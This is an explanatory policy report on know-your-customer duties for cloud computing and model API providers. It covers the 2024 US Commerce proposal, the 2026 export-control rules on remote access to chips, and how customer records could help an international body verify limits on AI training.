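# Know-your-customer rules for cloud services and AI model APIs as a source of reports for treaty verification

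## What is a know-your-customer rule, and what could a treaty body want from one?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires a company to collect and verify its customers' identities. Lawmakers often also require the company to keep the records and to report certain customers or transactions to a public authority. The best-known KYC rules apply to banks and are meant to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computers over the internet, which would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security noted in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) that other industries already had similar requirements.

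Some writers want to apply know-your-customer rules internationally. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international regulator require large cloud companies to identify every user above a set amount of computing, log what each one uses, refuse further computing to anyone unverified, and open the records to inspection. The idea is attractive because cloud companies already know a good deal about who uses their machines, while an international body trying to check an AI agreement would start out knowing very little.

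### Four duties, with a bank account as the example

A person who opens an account at an American bank sets all four duties in motion.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must identify the customer by obtaining a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number before it opens the account. A foreigner can give a passport number. A company gives a place of business instead of a home address.

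Because customers can give false names, the bank must also verify a customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can check documents, such as a passport, a driving licence or a company's articles of incorporation. It can also verify identity without documents, for instance by comparing the customer's answers with a credit agency's files or by asking other banks for references. The bank needs a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, not certainty, and its procedures must specify when to refuse or close an account if it cannot form that belief. Companies are harder to check because they can conceal the people who control them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists identifying those people among the duties of US financial institutions and describes the trouble shell companies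 have caused the authorities.

The bank then keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes, and its notes on the documents and identity checks for five years after it makes them.

The remaining duty is reporting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury, and may not tell the customer about the report.

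A bank keeps the information it gathers through identification, verification and record-keeping. It sends that information to the government unprompted only under a reporting duty, and only for transactions that meet the trigger. Without a reporting duty, a KYC rule can still help an investigator who already has a customer's name, but it is much less useful to an office that does not yet know which customer to ask about, as would usually be the case for an international body.

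### Renting computers and calling a model

Cloud companies sell two rather different things that matter for AI, and a KYC rule written for one does not automatically reach the other.

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented computing on which the customer runs software of its own choosing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), defined it as a product that provides processing, storage, networks or other fundamental computing resources, and on which the customer can run software that is "not predefined". The definition covers virtual private servers, whole physical machines and proxy services. This matters for AI because a customer can bring its own code and data, train a model on the rented chips, and take the finished model away.

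A model API lets a customer's software send requests to a provider's AI model and receive text, code or images in return. The customer never has a copy of the model and does not choose the software that runs it.

However, developers can also train one AI model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The strong model's developer has already paid for much of the computing behind those answers, so the imitator may need less of its own.

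Both markets also have resellers, which buy access from a provider and sell it to their own customers. The provider may then have the reseller's name but no information about the person using the service. The Bureau of Industry and Security said one reason for the 2024 proposal was that foreign resellers might not track users' identities, which makes it harder for investigators to get the names of malicious users.

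A provider holds two kinds of information. Account data covers who a customer is, how it pays, where it connects from and how much it uses. Content is what the customer sends, receives, stores or computes.

| | Rented computers | Model API |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Chips, storage and networks for its own software | Outputs of the provider's model |
| Account data on use | Number and type of chips, hours, how the chips connect | Number and timing of requests, volume of outputs |
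| Content | Code, training data, the finished model | Questions and answers |
| Bearing on a limit on training | The customer may train a model on the chips | The customer may train a model elsewhere on the outputs |

Account data alone can say quite a lot about training on rented chips. Egan and Heim observe that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of computing operations without looking at a customer's data. The sum is simple:

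operations = chips × operations per second for each chip × seconds × share of capacity in use

For example, in round figures, a customer who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of capacity performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider can get the number of chips and the hours from its own bill, but it may have to estimate the share of capacity used. From the bill alone, it can calculate a maximum, here about 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

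Account data for model APIs can lack even basic facts about who the customer is. In June 2026 the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

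### Why a limit on training would need both kinds of record

Proposals for an AI agreement often rely on measuring computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses thresholds on training computation and acknowledges that they are a substitute. A better agreement might permit a model once its developer had shown it to be safe, but the understanding of AI safety is too immature for that. The first tasks in verifying the thresholds are to locate the chips and to check that nobody is using the known ones for a large training run.

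Suppose states agree on such a limit and inspectors count the chips on each state's territory. A state could still get around the limit in at least two ways that a count on its own territory would miss.

A customer could train a model on computing rented abroad. Egan and Heim raised the same problem in 2023 about US export controls on AI chips: a Chinese company did not need to own a controlled chip if it could use one through the cloud, and no formal oversight mechanism covered that access. Under a treaty, the data centre would appear among the host country's facilities, while the customer would take the trained model home. The provider's customer record connects the model to the data centre.

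A developer could also distil another country's model by collecting its outputs through an API and training on them at home. This takes fewer chips than the developer would otherwise need, and if the saving is large enough, the training run stays under the limit and attracts no attention. The scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, and training a distilled model could fall below a similar threshold. The developer would not need to rent chips from a cloud provider, so the clearest evidence outside its own country may be in the account records of the company whose model it queried.

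So records of rented computing would not cover distillation, and records of API use would not cover a model trained from scratch on foreign machines.

### What a treaty body does with information

A treaty body here means an international organisation responsible for checking that states keep an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The verifier checks that the uses of computing a state has declared comply with the rules, and that the state has not left out any large uses. Both tasks start from declarations, which a state would normally make through a national authority, the government office that collects company declarations and passes them on.

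Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations by their own companies, wherever the chips are. State A declares none. A provider in state B reports to its government, from its customer records, that a company from A has rented 10,000 advanced chips for 90 days. B's national authority forwards the report to the treaty body, which compares it with A's declaration and finds that the two may conflict.

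The report narrows the search from a whole country to one customer, but it does not prove a violation. The company may have been running a finished model for its users, which also takes a great many chips. Egan and Heim warn that it is not always clear whether a customer is training a model or running one, that a customer's stated purpose is difficult to verify, and that some providers sell "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. They suggest that the type of cluster and the way its chips connect offer some guidance. The treaty body would therefore ask A for an explanation and B for the details of the order, and if the answers did not agree, it could ask to inspect.

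The record is worth having because A did not write it. The provider made it to send a bill. A record from a cloud company inside A would deserve less trust, since A's government could pressure the company. B's motives also matter, since it may want to protect a domestic firm's sales or embarrass a rival.

A treaty body should not expect too much from customer records. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which they think could check compliance largely on its own: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Customer records are not among the six, and look closer to what the same paper treats as supplements, such as satellite images. Their practical advantage is that providers already keep at least part of them for their own purposes, while many of the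 technical devices on the list do not exist yet or have never been seriously tested.

### No such body exists

As of December 2026, no AI treaty has a verification body. Twenty-nine countries signed an AI treaty in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The number of signatories later rose to 38, and Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* lists exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies and running joint projects among the organization's tasks, but not checking compliance.

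Calls for something stronger are recent. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, described existing protections as fragmented (allAfrica 2026, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*). He asked states to develop a framework within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*).

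The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have gone less far. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November their presidents reached an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement contains it, and President Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. For now, the value of KYC reports to a treaty body is a question of design, because nobody can observe how such a body uses them.

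### Five questions to ask of a report

A provider's report would be of use to a treaty body to the extent that it passes five tests.

- Is it relevant? It has to bear on something that the agreement limits. A trigger of $5,000 suits money laundering. A limit on training calls for a trigger in chip-hours, or in the volume of outputs drawn from a model.
- Is it accurate? The name should belong to whoever is really using the service, rather than to a shell company or a reseller, and the figure for computing should say whether it is a count or a ceiling.
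- Is it complete enough? When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began to split their payments, and Egan and Heim expect the same of large computing projects. In the invented case, a company that moved its run to a new provider every nine days would stay below 10²⁵ operations in each provider's books, even at full capacity. No reporting system catches everything, but this one would need some way to add the pieces together.
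- Is it timely? A bank has 30 days to report after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect. A cloud provider that noticed a 90-day run in its first week and kept to the 30 days would report with more than half of the run still to come. An annual return could arrive long after the model was in use.
- Is it lawful to share? US banks may give a report of suspicious activity to FinCEN, to American law enforcement and to their own supervisors, and the Code of Federal Regulations names no foreign or international recipient in that list. The facts underlying a report are easier to disclose, provided that nobody tips off the people involved. A treaty body would need a legal route of its own, written into the agreement and into the law of each state where the providers operate.

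## What did the 2024 Commerce Department proposal require of cloud providers?

The proposal of 29 January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and keep records about them, an idea the first Trump administration put forward to catch hackers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, a requirement the Biden administration added in 2023.

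### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them to steal data or attack infrastructure, and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records through legal process. Trump directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. He also authorised the Secretary to block or restrict accounts through two "special measures". The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

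The Commerce Department invited comments in September 2021 and received 21. It had not published a draft rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2(c), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to propose that providers report any foreign person who does business with them to train a large AI model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity (a "covered model"). At a minimum, the report had to identify the foreign person and disclose the existence of the training run. In section 4.2(d), he extended the customer checks to foreign companies that resell American computing.

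The requirement that cloud providers report AI training began as an addition to a rule against hacking, because of worries that foreigners would use the models to assist or automate cyberattacks.

The proposal imposed no immediate requirements. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations On AI Training And IaaS Providers* (2024) explains that the Commerce Department first had to consider comments and then issue a final rule.

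### Opening an account

The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to follow written procedures, called a customer identification program (CIP). Each provider would have written its own CIP to suit its size, products and risks. If the rule had taken effect as drafted, a provider would have followed its CIP when the company from state A asked for 10,000 advanced chips for 90 days.

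The provider must first establish whether the customer is foreign. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under American law and anyone located in the United States. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rule does not apply to the account. Providers therefore have to question American customers too, and must use reasonable diligence to check anyone who claims to be American. The law firm Akin, in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), interprets the draft as requiring providers to identify the beneficial owners of every account, including domestic ones.

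A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If three founders hold 45, 35 and 20 percent of the company, the first two qualify by their shares. The third qualifies only if she has substantial control. The department had not settled what "substantial control" meant and asked the public how to define it.

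The company might try to avoid the checks by renting through a Delaware subsidiary, which would itself be a US person. The provider would still have to look for foreign beneficial owners behind the subsidiary. However, only individuals can be beneficial owners, and a large company with many small shareholders may have no one who owns 25 percent. The provider would then have to rely on the control test.

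Our company is openly foreign, so the provider collects the following about it and its foreign beneficial owners:

- name, including every name under which the business trades;
- address, which for a company means its principal place of business, the jurisdiction under whose laws it exists, and the places from which it will use the service;
- means and source of payment, such as a card number, an account number or a virtual currency wallet;
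- email address and telephone number;
- the IP addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

The draft would require the provider to obtain all of this before opening the account, but the access records can't be collected until the customer starts using the service.

Unlike banks, providers would not have had to collect an identification number. The department left this out because public feedback had convinced it that checking national identification numbers would be unduly burdensome and was unnecessary for verifying identity. Even the shorter list would have changed practice at some companies. Commenters in 2021 said providers collected no uniform set of data, although they normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

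Next, the provider verifies the company's identity. It can use documents, other methods or both, provided it reaches a reasonable belief about who the customer and its beneficial owners are. Banks must meet the same standard, and Steptoe notes that the requirement to base the program on risk also resembles the banking rules. Steptoe warns that the department could find a program inadequate for failing to address the particular risks of the provider's business, even if the program met every specific requirement.

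If the provider cannot verify the company, its CIP must specify when to refuse the account, when to close an existing one, and how a legitimate customer can fix the problem. The CIP must also set the terms on which a customer may use an account in the meantime, for example with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Allowing such use is hard to reconcile with the requirement to verify identity before opening an account, and the department asked whether it should allow access before verification succeeded. The answer would matter for a large training run, since a customer could do a lot of computing with a few weeks of provisional access to 10,000 chips.

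Once the account is open, the customer must tell the provider when it adds a beneficial owner, and the provider must periodically check that the customer's information is still accurate. The provider must keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, compared with five years for the identifying information a bank collects from its customers. Only staff who need the records may have access to them, and the provider may share them with third parties only when doing so is lawful.

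### What the provider sends to the government

Most of this information stays with the provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security said one purpose of the records was to make it easier for law enforcement to request them.

Each year the provider sends the department a certification that describes how it verifies customers and how it detects malicious activity and the training of a covered model. The certification gives the number of customers but does not list them. It does list the provider's foreign resellers. It also gives the number of foreign accounts whose holders the provider has not verified, the steps the provider will take, and the date it will close those accounts. The provider also confirms that it has reviewed the program and updated it for new products and threats.

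| Document | Deadline | Information on customers |
|---|---|---|
| CIP certification | Every year, and after significant changes | Totals, foreign resellers, details of unverified foreign accounts |
| Copy of the written CIP | 10 days after a request | None on individual customers |
| Report on AI training | 15 days | Identity of the foreign customer and its owners, details of the run |
| Answer to follow-up questions | 15 days after a request | Whatever the department asks for |

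A provider could apply for an exemption from the CIP requirements. To qualify, it would have to set up a program to deter abuse of its services, with staff training and procedures for spotting and responding to warning signs ("red flags"), and have its board or senior management approve the program. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding. Cooperating voluntarily with investigators and joining an industry consortium for privacy-protecting data sharing would help the provider's application. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

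A provider exempt from the standard procedures would still have to report AI training. Its reports might therefore contain identity details that those procedures no longer required it to collect. The draft does not explain how the provider should obtain any details it had not collected.

The proposal's special measures could close a customer's account even if the customer had passed every check. The Secretary of Commerce could prohibit or restrict accounts for people in a particular foreign jurisdiction if a significant number of people there were using computing rented from American providers for malicious cyber activity, or reselling it to those who did. The Secretary could do the same to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. The Secretary would first have to weigh the competitive harm to American providers and the effect on legitimate business. A measure would last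 up to 365 days unless renewed. Under the preamble, it would take effect 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation would give providers at least 180 days before they had to act.

Training a large model would not by itself justify a special measure, because the grounds for one all concern malicious cyber activity. The department could therefore learn from a report that the company was training a covered model and have no power under this rule to stop it.

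### The training report

A provider would have to report whenever it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. A covered transaction is any transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a covered model. The phrase "for or on behalf of" means the rule would also cover a Delaware subsidiary renting chips for its foreign parent.

The definition of "knowledge" comes from US export rules. A provider knows something if it is sure of it, or if it is aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. The authorities can infer that awareness if the provider consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them, so telling its sales staff not to ask would not protect it. If a customer's contract says that it will train a model, the provider knows that it will. If the contract doesn't mention training, but the customer orders 10,000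 linked chips and asks the provider's engineers for help with its training software, the provider would have trouble denying awareness.

The draft does not expressly require providers to inspect what their customers are computing. But a provider's certification must describe its tools for detecting training runs, so the department evidently expected providers to have some. The department also asked commenters which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model covered by the rule.

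The draft contains four examples:

- A foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a covered model on an American provider's machines. This is the simplest case, and ours if the model is large enough.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing service. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. It must report, even though the deal looks like an investment and no customer has ordered any chips.
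- An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign one. The specifications are below the threshold at first, but changes during training give the American company reason to believe that the model will exceed it. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.
- An American company trains a covered model for a foreign one on computers housed in a building that belongs to someone else. The company doing the training reports, and the owner of the building does not.

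The second and third examples show that the duty extends beyond ordinary rentals. The third also means that a provider must revisit its decision after it signs the contract.

The provider has 15 calendar days to report a covered transaction after it occurs or after the provider learns of it. A "transaction" includes one that is proposed but not completed, and the form asks for the anticipated start date of the training. If our company signed on 1 March for a run beginning in April, the department could have the report by 16 March, before training started. If the provider only realised in May what the company was using the chips for, it would have 15 days from then. A provider that finds a mistake in a report also has 15 days to correct it.

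The preamble and the draft regulation differ on what goes into the report. The preamble mentions only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, and asks what else the department should require. Proposed section 7.308 already has a longer list. Its first part repeats most of the account data described above, and adds the ultimate beneficial owner and the location from which the request for training comes. The second part concerns the run:

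- the estimated number of computing operations, which for our company would be about 3 × 10²⁵;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the model of the main AI chips;
- policies for storing the trained model's weights securely and controlling access to them (the weights are the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies them has the model);
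- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that led to unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or to other major damage.

A provider could take the type of chip from its own order records. It would probably have to ask the customer about the number of operations and the security of the weights, and would then be passing on the customer's own declarations. The provider must still certify that the whole report is true, correct and complete.

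The list does not expressly include the number of chips or the location of the data centre, both of which the provider would know and an inspector would want. The Bureau could ask for more in a follow-up, but only about activities or risks of concern to US national security.

The proposal also left open how large a model had to be. To be covered, a model had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". It also needed capabilities that could assist or automate cyberattacks, such as finding vulnerabilities, choosing targets or spreading disinformation. A dual-use foundation model was defined as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that is useful in many contexts and performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public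 health.

Nobody can apply that definition to an order for chips, because it depends on what the finished model will be able to do. The department therefore planned to publish technical conditions in the Federal Register as separate interpretive rules, and any model that met them would count. The conditions might include an amount of computing used in training, which a provider could at least estimate. The department could have updated the conditions as the technology changed without rewriting the regulation, but commenters had to judge the reporting duty without knowing whether it would cover a few training runs a year or hundreds.

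The proposal defined "training" very broadly, as any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power. This would include a customer adapting an existing model, so the technical conditions would have been nearly the only limit on the number of reports.

Failing to report could bring a civil penalty under IEEPA of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, our company's order of 21.6 million chip-hours is worth about $43 million, so the penalty could reach $86 million. A wilful violation carries criminal penalties of a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

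### Resellers and subsidiaries

The company could instead rent the same chips from a reseller in its own country. The reseller is mostly outside American jurisdiction, so the department proposed to regulate it through its supplier.

An American provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller had a customer identification program (CIP) that met the required standard. The provider would have to submit a yearly certification for each foreign reseller and produce the reseller's written CIP within ten days if the department asked for it. If the provider received evidence that a reseller had no working CIP, or was not making a good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

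The reseller would have to report AI training to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass the report to the department, which would then have the name of the actual user. A provider that found a reseller failing to report would have to demand an explanation, and suspend service if the problem continued.

The deadlines can conflict, though. The reseller's 15 days can run from the day it learns of the training, but the American provider must forward the report within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller discovered a training run 40 days after the transaction and reported it that same day, the provider would already be ten days late.

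American resellers count as providers and would have had the same duties as the companies they buy from. To save them work, the department would have let them adopt the original provider's customer identification program (CIP) by agreement.

The proposal's definition of a provider excludes foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Several commenters had argued in 2021 that Trump's order concerned threats from American services and could not extend to those offered by foreign subsidiaries, and the department agreed. A foreign branch is covered because it is legally part of the American company. Our company could therefore approach an American provider's separately incorporated subsidiary, in Ireland for example, and the subsidiary would have no duty of its own to identify or report it. The subsidiary might count as a foreign reseller if it resold access to its parent's machines, but the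 draft does not address that case.

A foreign cloud company with operations in the United States may count as a US person, because the definition includes any person located there. Steptoe notes that the proposal could therefore cover a wide range of non-American companies.

The orders concern foreign customers of cloud infrastructure, so the reports would also leave out American customers training a model for themselves, however large the model. The draft covers services on which customers can run software of their choice, and model APIs fit that description poorly.

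### How many firms, and at what cost?

The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure covers a core group of American cloud providers. The higher figure adds all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020. The department acknowledged that most of these firms probably do not resell cloud computing, but it had no data on how many do.

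It put the cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The calculation for checking new customers shows where so wide a range comes from:

cost = firms × new accounts per firm × cost of checking each account

The department assumed that checking a new account would take an operations manager about 20 minutes and cost $39. In the low case, 20 firms each check 100 new accounts a year, for a total of about $78,000. In the high case, 1,837 firms each check 1,000, for a total of about $71.5 million. Keeping the programs up to date would add $97,440 to $72.8 million, and processing reports from resellers and reports on AI training would add $25,525 to $15.2 million.

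Neither estimate is a good guide to what would have happened. The high one includes hundreds of firms that may have nothing to do with cloud computing. The low one assumes 100 new accounts a year at each firm, which seems very few given that, according to the department, four large providers dominate the market. The department also estimated that a provider would need 20 minutes on average to complete an AI training report. That might be enough time to copy out a customer's details, but hardly enough to obtain its security policies and information on four years of incidents.

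The department could not count the foreign resellers, and it left their costs out of its estimate because foreign companies would bear them. It put the government's cost at $409,200, but the figures it gives (500 notifications, with two officials each spending ten hours on every one, at $102.30 an hour) come to about $1.02 million. It did not put a value on the benefits because it lacked the data to estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent.

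### Comments for and against

Commenters in 2021 were responding only to the Trump order, as nobody had yet proposed reporting AI training. They generally supported verifying customers' identities, and many wanted providers to keep records across a broad range of services. They disagreed about which companies to cover. Many wanted the widest possible definition of a provider, to catch more malicious activity, while others wanted to exclude companies that sold finished software or development platforms over the internet rather than computing itself. The department wrote a broad definition of rented computing that includes free trials and proxy services but excludes domain name registration.

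Some commenters thought that the scheme would fail because skilled hackers would evade identity checks. The department did not answer this directly, but its beneficial-owner requirements and periodic rechecks would make some kinds of deception harder. The objection is probably weaker for AI training than for hacking. A hacker needs a cheap server for a few days and can abandon a false identity afterwards. A company renting 10,000 chips has to negotiate a contract and pay tens of millions of dollars, and would find it harder to disappear. It could still use a front company, and the provider might have no reason to check who controls it.

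Most commenters expected compliance to be costly, and some asked to adapt the checks to their own risks. The department largely agreed, letting each provider write its own customer identification program as long as it met a common minimum. Commenters disagreed about exemptions. Many hoped that following good security practice would exempt them from the rules and their cost, while others thought any exemption was contrary to the purpose of the order. The department kept exemptions but required providers to apply for them.

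Commenters also raised concerns about European and Californian data protection law. The department replied that it had tried to make the rule consistent with national and international obligations, and that the law either did not protect the information or provided an exemption. It did not say which reason applied to which item. Some commenters warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers away. The department said it had tried to minimise the costs to American business and had drawn on the Treasury's procedures for sanctions.

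The second round of comments closed on 29 April 2024. In one response, *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology support customer identification as an important step despite its limitations. They recommend that the department postpone the monitoring of AI models until it has persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules.

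Waiting for allies to adopt similar rules first is sensible if the aim is to know about large training runs by foreign companies, because a company that wants to avoid an American report can rent from a provider in a country that doesn't require one. The case for waiting is weaker if the aim is to learn how such reporting works in practice, since allies would then have no example to copy. The department would normally have replied to these arguments when it issued a final rule.

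### What happened to the proposal

Only part of the proposal survived the Biden administration. It was still on the Bureau's regulatory agenda in December 2024, as reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which removed the instruction to propose reports on AI training and to extend customer checks to foreign resellers.

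Revoking Biden's Order 14110 did not directly remove the basis for identifying foreign customers. That basis is Order 13984, which depends on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that Trump continued in March 2026. The department could still pursue the customer checks and special measures. It might even argue for some form of AI reporting under its emergency powers, because the draft's legal authority line cites Order 13984 and omits Order 14110. However, the preamble attributes the training report to Order 14110 alone, which would make that argument harder.

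There is no sign that the department finalised the rule. In February 2026, a website that matches proposed rules with their final versions had no match for the Bureau of Industry and Security proposal. There is no clear sign of a formal withdrawal either. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises one edition of the department's agenda, which lists two other proposals as withdrawn but not this one. That is weak evidence, because the department could have withdrawn the rule before or after that edition. The proposal appears to be dormant, and it no longer has the order behind the part that matters most for AI.

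In November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, under which it also expects exporters to keep records of data centres' customer checks. The rule's regulatory number is 0694-AK50, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), while the 2024 proposal's is 0694-AJ35, so the November rule is a separate measure. It is part of the export controls.

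## Which customer checks on cloud computing are in force in the United States now?

With the 2024 proposal dormant, the customer checks on cloud computing in force in December 2026 come from export controls on AI chips. They apply mainly to companies that sell advanced chips abroad and data centres that install them. Before shipping chips to a foreign data centre, a supplier must find out who its customers are. The data centre needs a licence if it rents a large amount of computing to companies from China or certain other countries.

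The Export Administration Regulations require companies to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security before they send certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which the user or use of the goods changes within a foreign country. The Bureau added customer checks to these controls twice in 2026.

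### The January rule on sales to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. After President Trump announced a new policy on Nvidia's H200 chip, the Bureau agreed to consider applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a certification that the United States has enough of the chips, independent testing in the United States, and know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards.

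The safeguards concern people who use the chips over the internet. Without these safeguards, a Chinese company could lawfully import the chips and rent them to a customer that would never have received a licence. The company that runs the chips has to do the screening because it is the one that sees who connects to them. The Bureau can ask about the company's procedures before granting a licence, but afterwards it depends on the company, which is in China, to apply them honestly.

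### Why renting used to escape the chip rules

For years the Bureau regarded renting out computing as a service rather than an export. It gave that opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them abroad.

In October 2023 the Bureau restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not say whether renting the chips' computing power to such a company counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres that served Chinese customers from neighbouring countries, and probably to some smuggling.

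The Biden administration tried to close the gap in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and set limits that varied by country. It also controlled exports of the most advanced AI models' weights. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) explains that the rule presumed certain rentals of computing power would lead to an unlicensed export of such weights, and so restricted what cloud providers could offer Chinese customers.

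The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In between, the Bureau relied on warnings. It told suppliers that training AI models for Chinese companies on rented computers was a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

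### The November rule and its licence

The replacement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, although the Bureau is accepting comments until 18 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

New section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the sender knows they are going to a data centre that serves restricted companies on a large scale. In this report, restricted companies are those headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The data centre serves them on a large scale if it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for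 them. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules, and aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips.

The licence requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for those run by American companies. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

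The rule also covers chips already abroad. For example, a data centre in Portugal might buy 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for European customers and a year later rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The Bureau would treat the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator would need a licence even though the chips had not moved. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement and keep a record of the warning, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

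Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chip supplies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that applying for a licence by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) takes it to mean anything above 12,000,000 TPP, while WilmerHale says only that the Bureau appears to have that threshold in mind.

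Chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so section 744.24 does not cover computing rented from an American data centre, as National Law Review notes. A Chinese company that wants to rent 1,000 chips in Portugal may need to find a licensed operator, but the rule does not stop it from renting the same number in Virginia.

### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

The Bureau calculates a chip's TPP from the maker's performance figures:

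TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

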